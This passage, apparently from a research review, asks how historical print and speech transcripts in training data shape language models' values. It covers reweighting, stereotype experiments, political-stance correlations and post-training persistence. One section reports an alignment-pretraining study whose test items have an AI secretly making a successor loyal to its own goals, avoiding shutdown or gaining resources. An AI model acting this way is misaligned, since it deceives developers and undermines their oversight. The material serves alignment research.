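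Old print does add new people, since nearly all of its authors died before the web existed. The whole Harvard collection would also make an English-heavy mixture more varied in language, although it would mainly add German, French, Italian and Latin. Neither change would make the mixture more representative of people alive today, because some influence would shift from young men on Reddit to older, better-educated men of the 19th century.

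The size of the shift depends on how much of the training text comes from the archive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that women wrote 40 percent of a web mixture and 10 percent of an archive. If the archive replaced a tenth of the web text, women's share would fall from 40 to 37 percent. If it replaced half, their share would fall to 25 percent.

### Giving some documents more weight

A developer could try to correct the skew by giving more weight to documents from underrepresented groups, but would first have to decide what the collection should represent. Beelen and colleagues distinguish a sample that matches the proportions of what was originally printed from one that represents each group equally. For 19th-century books, matching the original proportions would keep women's share small. Equal representation would correct for the unfairness of Victorian publishing, but the collection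 would no longer resemble what Victorians could read.

Suppose an archive holds 100 equally long documents, 10 by women and 90 by men. (These numbers are invented, but women's share is the same as for 19th-century books in the Library of Congress.) To give men and women equal influence, a developer would need to give each woman's document nine times the weight of a man's.

The price is a smaller effective sample. This is the number of equally weighted documents that would give an equally precise average, and survey researchers calculate it as

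$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of document $i$. The weights add up to 10 × 9 + 90 × 1 = 180, and their squares add up to 10 × 81 + 90 × 1 = 900. The effective sample is therefore 180² / 900 = 36 documents, or 36 percent of the original. It shrinks because half of the result now depends on only ten documents, so one eccentric woman counts as much as nine men.

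If a group wrote a share $q$ of the documents and the developer raises its influence to one half, the formula simplifies to $4q(1-q)$:

| Women's share of documents | Weight of each woman's document | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 | 96% |
| 25% | 3 | 75% |
| 10% | 9 | 36% |
| 1% | 99 | 4% |

(All numbers invented.)

Weighting therefore loses little information when the imbalance is moderate but a great deal when it is extreme. It is still better than discarding men's documents until the numbers match, which would leave only 20 of the 100.

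The formula applies to averages, such as the share of authors who approve of something. A language model also learns grammar and facts from the men's documents, so weighting does less harm overall than the 36 percent figure implies. But giving a document a weight of nine means in practice training on it nine times, slightly more than the seven repetitions of the best web pages in the Olmo example. Repeating a document adds no new opinions and makes the model more likely to memorise the text.

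A developer also has to know who wrote what. In the 1860 figures, the author's sex is unknown for 37 of 222 novels, or one in six. The share would be far higher for newspapers, because most Victorian articles were unsigned.

Even with perfect labels, giving more weight to women's writing would raise the influence of opposing opinions, including both Millicent Fawcett's case for women's suffrage and the women's appeal against it. That is fair if the aim is to represent women who published, but it may disappoint a developer who expects the weighting to make a model more feminist.

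### Views nobody recorded

No set of weights can bring back a view that is missing from the documents. Suppose that people in 1880 disagreed about whether housemaids should have every Sunday off. Among published authors, 30 percent of the men and 60 percent of the women who wrote about it were in favour. Among housemaids, 95 percent were in favour, but none of them published anything. (These numbers are invented too.)

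Weighting men and women equally gives 45 percent in favour. A developer could give women more weight, but the result could never exceed 60 percent, because a weighted average cannot be higher than its highest input. The housemaids' share of the text in the mixture formula is zero, so they contribute nothing to the result at any weight.

Weighting by sex could hide the problem. The corpus would seem representative because women's writing would count for half of it, but many of those women employed housemaids and had their own reasons to want them to work on Sundays. Even if one housemaid had published, giving her writing a large weight would treat her personal opinions as those of her whole class.

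Even finding out what is missing can be hard. Beelen and colleagues estimated the gaps in the scanned newspapers by comparing the collection with a press directory that Charles Mitchell began in 1846 for publishers and advertisers. The directory left out several suffragette publications. Historians could notice the omission because those publications survive in print, but no directory lists the opinions that people only spoke aloud.

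Court records sometimes preserve the words of people who never published. TypewriterCorpus includes the testimony of a housemaid at the Old Bailey, perhaps several pages of it. But the lawyers asked her about the facts of the case, such as when she had last seen the silver spoons, and had no reason to ask for her moral views, such as how people should spend Sundays.

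## How far does changing the training mix change a model's dispositions?

To find out how much training on an archive would change a model, researchers have to train the same model on different mixes and compare the results, because studying the archive alone can't show this. They have done this with text about AI, with stereotypes, and with small collections of old and new English. In one of these experiments, adding about 1 percent of new text made a very large difference. None of the experiments tested the moral judgements that old print or recorded speech would be most likely to change.

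### Adding text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They varied only the text about AI. One model got the ordinary mix, and another got the same mix with most discussion of AI removed. Two more got the ordinary mix plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film summaries, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves well in one model's documents and misbehaves in the other's.

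The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model has to design its successor, and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The second answer is misaligned, meaning it goes against what the developers intend. In every question, the misaligned answer would help an AI with goals of its own, for instance by getting it more resources or preventing a shutdown.

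For 2,671 of the questions, each synthetic set contained an average of about 2,800 documents per question describing a similar situation. Training on these documents is close to teaching the answers, so the researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks.

| Training text | Misaligned answers, questions with matching documents | Misaligned answers, questions without them |
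|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% on well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |
| About 1% on misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |

The documents about well-behaved AI worked almost equally well on both sets of questions, so the model must have learned something more general than the answers. The documents about misbehaving AI had a small effect on the questions they matched and none on the others.

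Random guessing would produce 50 percent misaligned answers, so the model trained on the ordinary mix had only a weak preference for behaving well, and the model trained on stories of misbehaving AI had no clear preference either way. Only the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI had a strong preference for behaving well.

Tice and colleagues seem to have trained each version once. Their error bars show how much the answers varied with the format of the prompt, but not how much a second training run would have differed. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 45 to 9 percent, but it could explain a rise from 45 to 51. The filtered model is also a less exact comparison than it seems, because the filter flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, including stories about hostile non-human minds, and the researchers replaced the flagged data with repeats of other documents.

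The differences between the models shrank in post-training but did not disappear.

### Why old print may have less influence

The mixture formula suggests how 1 percent of the text could have such a large effect. If the AI in the added documents always behaves well, those documents would need 80 percent of the weight in the model's answers to cut misaligned answers from 45 to 9 percent, since 0.2 × 45 = 9. At 1 percent of the text, they would get that weight if the questions were about 400 times more likely in them than in the rest of the mix. That is possible, because few web pages describe an AI assistant deciding whether to deceive its developers.

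Old print about marriage or work would be mixed with much more text on the same subjects. Millions of web pages are relevant when someone asks whether a mother should take a job, so a 1 percent share of old print would add little. In the invented example about married women's paid work, an archive with a 5 percent share raised condemnation on a neutral prompt only from 10 to 13.5 percent.

The same calculation fails for the documents about misbehaving AI. If they also supplied 80 percent of the answer, misaligned answers should have risen to 0.2 × 45 + 80 = 89 percent, but they rose to only 51, possibly because people usually write about misbehaving AI with disapproval. A model trained on such writing might still associate the misaligned answer with bad behaviour, even after training on thousands of stories in which an AI chooses it. If so, adding an archive full of cruelty might do less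 harm than the formula predicts, at least where its writers, or others in the training text, condemn the cruelty.

Text about AI also describes the character that the model is playing, as in a story about an AI assistant that accepts a shutdown. A sermon from 1880 on how a husband should behave would change the model's dispositions only if the model generalized from the husband's duties to its own answers.

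*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how far training data can change a model's dispositions. The researchers fine-tuned ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions reflected one belief about oneself, such as being incapable or being lovable. When the models were then given other kinds of questions, such as why something had happened or how to cope with it, they chose replies that fitted the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before fine-tuning.

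For three of the models, the researchers also presented the same sentences in other ways. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Presentation of the sentences | Increase in replies that fit the belief |
|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 points |
| The thoughts of a person called Sam | 16.5 points |
| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 points |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 points |

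The other two models showed the same order. Sentences about Sam had three quarters of the effect of the model's own replies, and even the worksheet had half. Text about other people therefore seems to influence a model a good deal, though less than examples of its own behaviour do. Training on Sam's thoughts also changed how the models judged Jordan, who never appeared in the training text.

The thought record was written in the first person but had less effect than the reports about Sam, so the first person is not enough to make a text influential. A Victorian diary might therefore affect an assistant no more than a Victorian novel does.

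These models were trained on one belief at a time, and mixing in a second weakened the effect. An archive contains many conflicting beliefs, so its influence should be weaker still, except on subjects where nearly all its writers agreed.

### Descriptions of what people want

Most old print and recorded speech is about people. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested whether descriptions of people change how a model treats them. They started with 1,625 situations in which someone, such as a researcher surveying a field, uses an AI chatbot. From these they generated four sets of about 12,400 documents, which had the same tasks, settings and genres and differed only in the users' main motive. The users want to help others in one set, exploit others in another, pursue legitimate goals of their own in a third, and simply finish the task in the fourth.

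The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on each set and had the copies play a trust game. The model starts with $10 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount sent triples, and the other player may send some of it back. In some rounds, the model first saw a record of ten earlier exchanges in which the other player had either returned much of the money or kept nearly all of it.

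| Other player and record | Sent after training on helpful users | Sent after training on exploitative users |
|---|---|---|
| Person, generous record | about $8.60 | $7.30 |
| Chatbot user, generous record | about $8.60 | $3.70 |
| Person, exploitative record | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Random device, exploitative record | $5.40 | $7.19 |

The model trained on exploitative users sent almost nothing to a person who had cheated others but most of its money to a device with the same record. It had evidently learned to distrust people, since a general reluctance to send money would have affected the device too. It also attributed bad intentions to 78 percent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 percent for the other models. On a questionnaire, it described the world in general as less good and less safe.

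Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiments with OLMo 3.1 32B and got most of the same results. The copy trained on helpful users sent an unfamiliar person $3.40, compared with $1.10 from the copy trained on exploitative users. But the more trusting copy expected slightly less money back ($12.60 versus $13.20). Both copies also sent more to a device than to a person with the same bad record, so the finding about devices is less general than the finding about trust.

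The model's beliefs about users shifted even when documents about exploitative users made up only 1 percent of the fine-tuning text. They also shifted with a new set of documents that avoided describing how the assistant behaves. A model trained instead on documents about misaligned AI ended up with different beliefs and behavior. Descriptions of people can therefore affect a model independently of descriptions of AI.

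This is the best evidence that a transcript or an old newspaper could change how a model treats the people who use it. Real sources would probably have a smaller effect, because every document in a set presented the same motive as an established fact or a background assumption, while an archive includes people with good, bad and mixed motives. The model was also a finished assistant, trained on a concentrated batch of these documents at the end of its training. The nearest natural equivalent might be a large collection of crime reports or thrillers, where a stranger with a request often means harm.

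### Stereotypes in small models

Researchers have to repeat pretraining, not just fine-tune, to see what a model would be like if it had learned from a different corpus from the start. This is practical only with small models. Trhlik and colleagues, who counted more toxic sentences in the BabyLM corpus than in Wikipedia and books, also trained new models on altered versions of that corpus. Each run took about 30 hours on one graphics chip, compared with more than 500 for BERT, the older model that theirs resemble.

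The researchers measured bias with pairs of sentences, one stereotypical and the other not. A model that prefers each kind half the time scores 50, and a higher score means more stereotyping. Across nine BabyLM models, those with better language skills were also more biased (correlation 0.83). An altered corpus could therefore reduce bias just by making the model worse at English, so they needed control runs.

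Their first experiment balanced the corpus by gender. Words for men were twice as common as words for women (2.07 versus 1.03 percent). For every sentence with a gendered word, the researchers added a copy with the gender switched, so "She fixed the engine" would follow "He fixed the engine." The copies made the corpus 59 percent larger. For comparison, they trained another model on the original corpus plus the same number of randomly chosen duplicates.

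The balanced corpus clearly reduced bias. The random duplicates lowered it only slightly, although they reduced the model's language skills as much as the balanced corpus did. The drop in bias with the balanced corpus also appeared in four training runs with different random starting points.

The second experiment removed every sentence that a classifier had flagged as toxic or hateful, 3.39 percent of the total, and bias fell substantially. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered the model's language scores just as much but did not reduce bias as much. When Llama 3.3 70B instead rewrote the toxic sentences more mildly, bias fell surprisingly little. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that Llama may have added biases.

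A small part of a corpus can have a noticeable effect on a model that learns from it throughout training. The toxic sentences in BabyLM probably come mostly from film subtitles, so a developer who adds subtitles to get more dialogue may also strengthen the model's stereotypes.

These tests measure which sentences a model assigns a higher probability, and they include no moral questions. A model can assign a higher probability to sentences in which nurses are women without generating claims that women ought to be nurses. The models are also far too small to generate a discussion of that question.

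### Film dialogue by decade

In *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer from Film Data*, Bertsch, Oh and colleagues (2022) continued BERT's pretraining on film subtitles, separately for each decade from the 1910s to the 2010s. They then compared the models' internal representations of sentences, using six tests of whether men's names and words such as "he" were closer than their female equivalents to careers (as opposed to family life) and to mathematics and science (as opposed to the arts).

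BERT had no significant gender association in these tests before the extra training. The 1910s and 1920s models each had one in five of the six tests. This table shows the size of the effect in three of them:

| Closer to men than to women | 1910s | 1920s | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careers (words such as "he" and "she") | 0.53 | 0.84 | −0.05 | −0.48 | 0.53 |
| Careers (first names) | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
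| Science (words such as "he" and "she") | 0.46 | 0.81 | −0.73 | −0.08 | −0.23 |

(Negative numbers mean closer to women.)

Bertsch and colleagues conclude that more recent films produce fewer and weaker associations. This is true overall, but most of the change happened between the 1920s and the 1930s, and in the first row the 2010s model matches the 1910s one.

They offer two explanations for the break. Sound arrived around 1930, so films had far more dialogue. Hollywood producers also adopted the Hays Code in 1930, which required them to uphold society's standards without commenting on them, and films largely stopped discussing whether women should have careers. A third possibility is that the earliest models are less reliable, because silent films contain few words and those models probably had much less text to learn from. Any of these could explain the break without a change in Americans'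 views about women in 1930.

To test for racial bias, the researchers looked for the stereotype of the angry black woman. They found it in the models for the 1960s, 1970s, 1990s and 2000s, but in none for earlier decades. They think the test probably missed the racism in earlier films because those films used slurs for black characters and hardly contained the names and terms in the test, such as "African American". A model trained on old newspapers could pass a modern test of racial bias for the same reason.

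### An old encyclopaedia and recent speech

*Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (Vaira, Chavales and Nugues, 2026) is the most direct comparison between old print and a speech-heavy corpus. The researchers trained small models on 10 million or 37 million words from either the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* or the 2026 version of the BabyLM corpus, which mixes transcribed speech with simple Wikipedia articles and other text. The models in each pair, one per corpus, had the same design and training procedure apart from the text and the vocabulary learned from it.

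The model trained on BabyLM did better on grammar, winning all 20 comparisons on a test of telling correct sentences from faulty ones. The model trained on Britannica won 18 of 20 comparisons on a test of keeping track of things, such as which objects are in which box after several moves. Long articles that stay on one subject may be better practice for this. The median Britannica article has 318 words, while half of the documents in BabyLM have five or fewer.

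The grammar result is more reliable than the tracking result. At 10 million words, Britannica's lead on the tracking test averaged about 20 points when the small models also trained on larger models' predictions. Without those predictions, Britannica led by 3 points in one run and trailed by 6 in the other.

Vaira and colleagues did not test the models' values, though they warn that a model trained on the encyclopaedia may reproduce its dated views. Any moral difference between the models would have been hard to attribute to one cause, because the two corpora differ in date, subject matter and whether the text was written or spoken.

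### Correlations between data and answers

Correlational studies cover larger models and questions closer to values. They compare the training data with the models' outputs, without changing the data.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, did this for eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and law and order. They sampled hundreds of thousands of documents from the training data of Olmo 3 7B and had language models find the political ones and label whether each supported or opposed a policy. The stance of a dataset on an issue is then

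$$\text{stance} = \frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

where $S$ is the number of supporting documents and $O$ the number of opposing ones. It runs from −1, when every document opposes the policy, to 1, when every document supports it. To get a comparable figure for the model, the researchers asked it to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, 2,160 times each.

Across the eight issues, the policies that the training data favoured most were generally the ones Olmo's base model favoured most. The base model's correlation was 0.92 with its pretraining data and 0.91 with its midtraining data. The correlation was 0.88 for Falcon2, which was trained on different data, and 0.66 for Pythia. With only eight issues, the Pythia result could be due to chance.

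These figures are high, but they are weak evidence of what a different mix would do. The positions in the study's four pretraining datasets are very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between datasets. Olmo's answers would therefore probably correlate almost as well with Falcon's training data, which Olmo was not trained on, as with its own. Researchers would need a dataset with clearly different politics, perhaps a large archive of old print, to separate the effect of a model's own data from the effect of what all web text has in common.

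Suppose 300 documents in a web mix support easier divorce and 100 oppose it, so the mix has a stance of (300 − 100) / 400 = 0.5. Adding an archive with 20 supporting documents and 80 opposing ones would lower that to (320 − 180) / 500 = 0.28. We can't tell from the correlation whether the model's own stance would fall by as much, by less or not at all. Ceron and colleagues also say their results do not establish cause.

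In another correlational study, *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) had base models generate text from only the marker that opens a document. They used GPT-4o-mini to sort thousands of these texts by type. For models trained on three public datasets, they compared each type's share of the generated texts with its share of the training data.

| Type of text | Correlation between share of data and share of output |
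|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.92 |
| Reference works | 0.83 |
| Academic writing | 0.82 |
| Program code | 0.68 |
| Books | 0.37 |

One possible explanation is that models learn little from books, which would be bad news for anyone hoping to influence a model with an archive, but there are others. With only three datasets, there is little variation from which to detect a correlation. The sorting procedure also checked whether a text looked like a web page before checking whether it looked like a book, so it may have misfiled some stories.

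A source's share of tokens can also differ from its share of documents. Given no prompt, a model begins a new document, and books are very long documents. If a book has 100,000 tokens and a web page has 1,000, an archive of books that supplies 10 percent of the tokens supplies only one document for every 900 web pages. A model could learn a great deal from those books and still hardly ever start writing one unprompted. Besides, the study measured genre, and a model can write in the style of a web page while expressing a norm it learned from a novel.

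Liu and colleagues also tested one of their correlations by experiment. Across 92 models, those whose unprompted output looked more like web text tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The researchers trained new 460-million-parameter models on mixes with different shares of web text, keeping the other sources in the same proportions to one another. Accuracy fell as the web share rose, as predicted. A second measure, which compared the probabilities of true and false answers, was slightly better with 50 percent web text than with 30. Each model trained on only 10 billion tokens, so the results are weak evidence about truthfulness, but training models on controlled mixes is the right method for studying values.

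### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have raised the share of transcripts or historical print in a modern training mix and then measured the model's values. The builders of vintage models have come close, but they removed modern text altogether. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on several historical sources, but they acknowledge that they did not systematically study how the proportions of those sources affect the model.

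Such an experiment would not have to repeat all of pretraining, because Tice and colleagues found that adding their documents only in midtraining gave most of the benefit. A team could start from a copy of Olmo 3 saved before midtraining and replace 5 percent of a 100-billion-token midtraining mix. The existing speech collections could supply the 5 billion tokens needed.

The main difficulty is separating the date of a text from its genre. Court decisions could help, because judges have written about marriage, work and punishment in much the same form for two centuries, and the Common Pile includes decisions from both ends of that period. The best material for studying scanning errors is probably Boston Public Library's newspaper collection. Cargnelutti and colleagues released two transcriptions of the same pages, printed between 1795 and 1930. The better one has 16.3 billion tokens, and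 the Tesseract one has 14.7 billion.

| Text that fills the 5 percent | Compare with | Effect the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| More web pages | No other version | None, since this is the control |
| Court decisions before 1931 | Court decisions since 2000 | Date |
| Court decisions since 2000 | More web pages | Legal writing |
| Old newspapers, better transcription | More web pages | Old newsprint |
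| Old newspapers, Tesseract transcription | Better transcription | Scanning errors |
| Podcast transcripts | More web pages on the same subjects | Speech |

The team would train each version several times with different random starting points, because two runs on the same text can also differ. Before training, it would choose a few hundred moral questions, some on matters where opinion has changed, such as divorce and the physical punishment of children, and others where it hardly has, such as theft.

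Each question would need three versions: one in plain modern English, one in the language of the period, and one asking what most people in 1900 believed. Because these are base models, the team could measure the probabilities of approval and condemnation directly, without sampling answers. The team would need that precision because the shift on neutral questions is likely to be small.

| Result | Interpretation |
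|---|---|
| Only answers about 1900 change | The model knows more about old norms but does not apply them by default |
| Answers in period language change too | Old wording brings out old norms |
| Answers in modern English change after old court decisions but not after recent ones | The date of the text has changed the model's disposition |
| They change equally after both | Legal writing is responsible, whatever its date |
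| Answers about theft change as much as those about divorce | The new text has made the model less reliable in general |

Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to train one model on 550 billion tokens. At that rate, midtraining a model of the same size on 100 billion tokens would take about 3,600 hours, and six versions with three runs each would take roughly 65,000. A pilot with models as small as those of Liu and colleagues would take only 48 chip-hours a run, but the models' reading comprehension might be too poor for their answers to mean much.

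## Do the effects survive post-training?

Most people only use language models that have gone through post-training, and researchers disagree about how much the pretraining mixture still influences a model after that. Some think post-training sets an assistant's values, so a developer could add a whole archive to pretraining and still end up with much the same assistant. Others think pretraining leaves tendencies that post-training weakens but doesn't remove.

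### Stances learned from example dialogues

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) supports the first view. The researchers fine-tuned each of four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on example dialogues. One set, WildChat, contains real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and the other, Alpaca, contains synthetic instructions with answers.

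To measure values, the researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o rated whether the answers supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these ratings and agreed with 92 percent.

The models quickly took on the stance of the dialogues. Training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 points, and that probability was close to its peak after only 9 percent of the training steps. Training on Alpaca left neutrality almost unchanged but raised support by 15 points. These shifts fit the data, in which 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. The makers of both datasets wanted to teach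 models to follow instructions and had no particular values in mind.

The next stage was preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Bhatia and colleagues slightly overstate their findings when they conclude that this stage rarely changes the values set by the dialogues. With one of the three algorithms they tried, support rose by 18 points on immigration, more than Alpaca had added, and by 27 points on climate change.

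The changes were mostly small because the two answers in a pair usually take the same stance and differ in style. The researchers also wrote new pairs with opposite stances and marked the supportive answer as better. Training on these pairs with another algorithm, direct preference optimisation, raised support for immigration by 53 points. A third algorithm, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, had almost no effect even with the new pairs.

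The study shows that a few thousand steps of fine-tuning can change the stance a model expresses. Because all four base models had been through ordinary pretraining, it can't show whether a model with a different pretraining mixture would express the same stance after the same fine-tuning. The study explicitly leaves the role of pretraining to later work.

### Text about AI, after post-training

Tice and colleagues did vary the pretraining text, so their models differed only in what they had learned about AI. All the models then went through the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations, followed by about 270,000 preference pairs. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer on the questions with matching documents. After post-training, the researchers asked the questions with several opening instructions, and the table includes two of them.

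| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model | Post-trained, "AI assistant" | Post-trained, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| Misbehaving AI added throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Misbehaving AI added in midtraining only | 67% | 47% | 42% |
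| Misbehaving AI added at the very end only | 74% | 48% | 43% |

The documents about well-behaved AI still made a large difference after post-training. The model trained on them had been 36 points ahead of the one trained on the ordinary mix, and was 25 points ahead afterwards with the most favourable instruction. The gap was about as large on the questions without matching documents, at 7 versus 31 percent.

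The fourth row does not fit the second view well. A model trained on stories of misbehaving AI throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than the model that was not. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct later, as other researchers have found with toxic text. But the models trained on such stories only late in pretraining still behaved worse than the ordinary model, although they had received about a tenth as many stories as the model trained on them throughout.

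The model in the fourth row had already begun to improve before post-training, early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on stories of misbehaving AI. The researchers can't explain why. Each version was trained only once, so the early improvement could be due to chance.

The experiment may overstate how much of the effect survives in a commercial assistant. The experiment's post-training included no reinforcement learning and taught safety mostly through requests for dangerous or toxic content, which have little to do with whether an AI should deceive its developers. The researchers also tested OLMo 2 7B, a finished assistant trained on none of their documents, and it chose the misaligned answer in 8 percent of cases. OLMo 2 differs in other ways, but its score suggests that developers can reach the same result without changing what pretraining teaches about AI.

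A second test, closer to everyday morals, includes questions such as whether it is acceptable to destroy someone's business in revenge. It measures traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. The base models differed on some of these traits, but post-training removed most of the differences. If the norms in old print respond to post-training more like these traits than like choices about AI, less of their influence would survive.

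### Reverting towards pretraining

Even when post-training hides an influence, further training might bring it back. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models are elastic, like a spring that returns to its old shape. Their theory treats a model as a way of compressing text, where better prediction means better compression. Suppose that a model has learned from pretraining text and post-training text and then trains on a small third dataset. Its fit to each of the first two gets worse, roughly in inverse proportion to their size:

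$$|D_{\text{pre}}| \, \Delta_{\text{pre}} \approx |D_{\text{post}}| \, \Delta_{\text{post}}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta$ is how much worse the model fits it. Tice and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens before post-training, and then on about 4 billion tokens of example conversations. By this rule, a little further training would do about 140 times as much damage to what the models learned from the conversations as to what they learned in pretraining.

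To test the idea, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and then negative film reviews. The more safe answers or positive reviews a model had trained on, the faster its score fell once the unsafe or negative ones began, before levelling off. The drop was steeper in larger models and those with more pretraining, so the problem would be worse in the best current systems.

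These experiments don't establish that the models were returning to what they had learned in pretraining. A model that trains on negative reviews will write negative reviews, whatever its pretraining text was like, and a score that has dropped a long way has little room to drop further. The theory also treats the datasets as if the model had learned them all together, so that order makes no difference, but order seems to matter a great deal in the table above.

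A later paper, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), finds that some examples trigger the reversion much more than others, and that the strongest triggers are examples whose answers are far from what the aligned model would have predicted. If the same holds for old norms, a company that fine-tunes an archive-trained assistant on, say, customer emails would probably see little change unless those emails clashed with what post-training had taught.

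Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ran a cleaner test of hidden influence in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They made six copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 1B and trained each on a different set of 500 million tokens at the end of pretraining. One copy received ordinary web pages, and another received safety text, which pairs harmful requests and unsafe draft answers with criticism or corrections. They then trained all six on the same example dialogues, and the copies scored almost the same on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability.

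Then the researchers gave all the copies the same preference training, which rewarded helpful answers and, as a side effect, made the models refuse less. The web copy's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32 points and the safety copy's by 24. When the researchers instead used reinforcement learning to teach these two copies to find greatest common divisors, the refusal rate fell by 17 points for the web copy and 6 for the safety copy. The last pretraining text had therefore made a difference that the tests after the first stage of post-training did not detect.

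Several details matter for anyone who wants to add old print or speech:

- Another copy received prose about how AI models should behave and what people value. It had no consistent advantage over the web copy, so text that states norms may do less than text that shows someone judging particular cases.
- The safety text helped only when it came last. If 500 million tokens of web text followed it, most of the benefit disappeared.
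- The benefit shrank from 9 points to 3 when the added text fell from about 1 percent of earlier training to 0.1 percent, and a gap of 3 points could be due to chance.

The experiment proposed earlier would add 5 billion tokens to Olmo 3's midtraining, equal to less than 0.1 percent of its pretraining tokens. By the standard of Lu and colleagues, the effect on a finished assistant might be too small to detect. But Tice and colleagues also trained a model with documents about well-behaved AI added only in midtraining, so that they made up about 0.1 percent of all its training text. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned answer 14 percent of the time, 20 percentage points less than the ordinary model. As with base models, the amount needed probably depends on how much other text covers the same subject.

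The result on refusal also provides little evidence about moral judgement. The safety copy refused harmless requests more often too, and the two copies' answers differed at most slightly in harmfulness, as rated by a program.

### Why both views could be right

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they compare different things. Suppose a developer trains two base models, one on web text and one on web text plus an archive, and then fine-tunes a copy of each on each of two sets of dialogues, producing four assistants. The table shows how often each assistant might approve of hitting a child who lies.

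| Pretraining text | Dialogues that mostly stay neutral | Dialogues that mostly agree with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 5% | 30% |
| Web and archive | 10% | 45% |

(All numbers invented.)

Bhatia and colleagues compared results along a row, and Tice and colleagues compared them down a column. In this example, the dialogues matter more than the archive, but the archive matters with either set of dialogues. Testing whether real assistants follow this pattern would require filling in all four cells, which none of these studies did for ordinary moral questions.

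The studies also used different measures. In one, the models could answer freely and avoid taking a side, while in the other they had to pick one of two options. If asked whether a wife should obey her husband, an assistant trained on WildChat might say that couples see this differently, but it might choose yes if it had to answer yes or no. A developer who looked only at its free answers would conclude that post-training had removed the old norm.

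Subject matter could explain part of the disagreement too, since post-training covers some subjects much better than others. People often discuss immigration and abortion with chatbots, but few of the conversations used in post-training concern an AI that could secretly change its successor's goals. Most moral questions in old print, such as how to treat one's parents, are closer to immigration in how often they come up.

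The effect of model size is harder to assess. The models in these studies have at most 13 billion parameters, and most have 8 billion or fewer. Ji and colleagues found that larger models revert more strongly, but developers also give their largest models far more post-training than any of these researchers could afford.

### Post-training a vintage model

Builders of vintage models face the opposite problem, because ready-made post-training data is modern and could overwrite the norms they want to preserve. For talkie, Levine and colleagues therefore took passages from old books with a regular layout, including etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopaedias and collections of fables. They turned these passages into instructions with answers and fine-tuned the base model on them.

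This keeps modern text out of the first stage, but it still changes the model's norms. Etiquette manuals give rules for behavior and seldom mention that anyone disagrees with them. A model that learns from such books how to answer questions could become more genteel and more certain than the mix of newspapers, novels and court cases it was pretrained on.

The later stages did bring in modern influence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated talkie's answers to synthetic prompts, and preference training moved talkie towards the higher-rated ones. Its average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A final round trained talkie on selected conversations it had with Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this pulls talkie's behaviour away from its period. After going through the process, a smaller, earlier version wrote in listicles, the numbered lists typical of web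 articles and chatbots.

The lists are a matter of style, and the judge scored how well talkie followed instructions. The judge could still have scored milder opinions higher, for instance if it rated a harsh answer about servants as unhelpful. Anyone could check this by asking the base and instruction-tuned versions of talkie the twelve moral questions, since both are public. The team hopes to use vintage base models as judges instead.

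Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM. Each answer in its fine-tuning data may contain only words from one pre-1913 source passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou", and a program discards any answer that contains other words. Claude Opus wrote the instructions for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them for modern knowledge. The team then trained a copy of its own model to write instructions for more answers, and kept 287,860 instruction-answer pairs after another language model filtered them. A few longer dialogues use speeches from Victorian parliamentary debates word for word.

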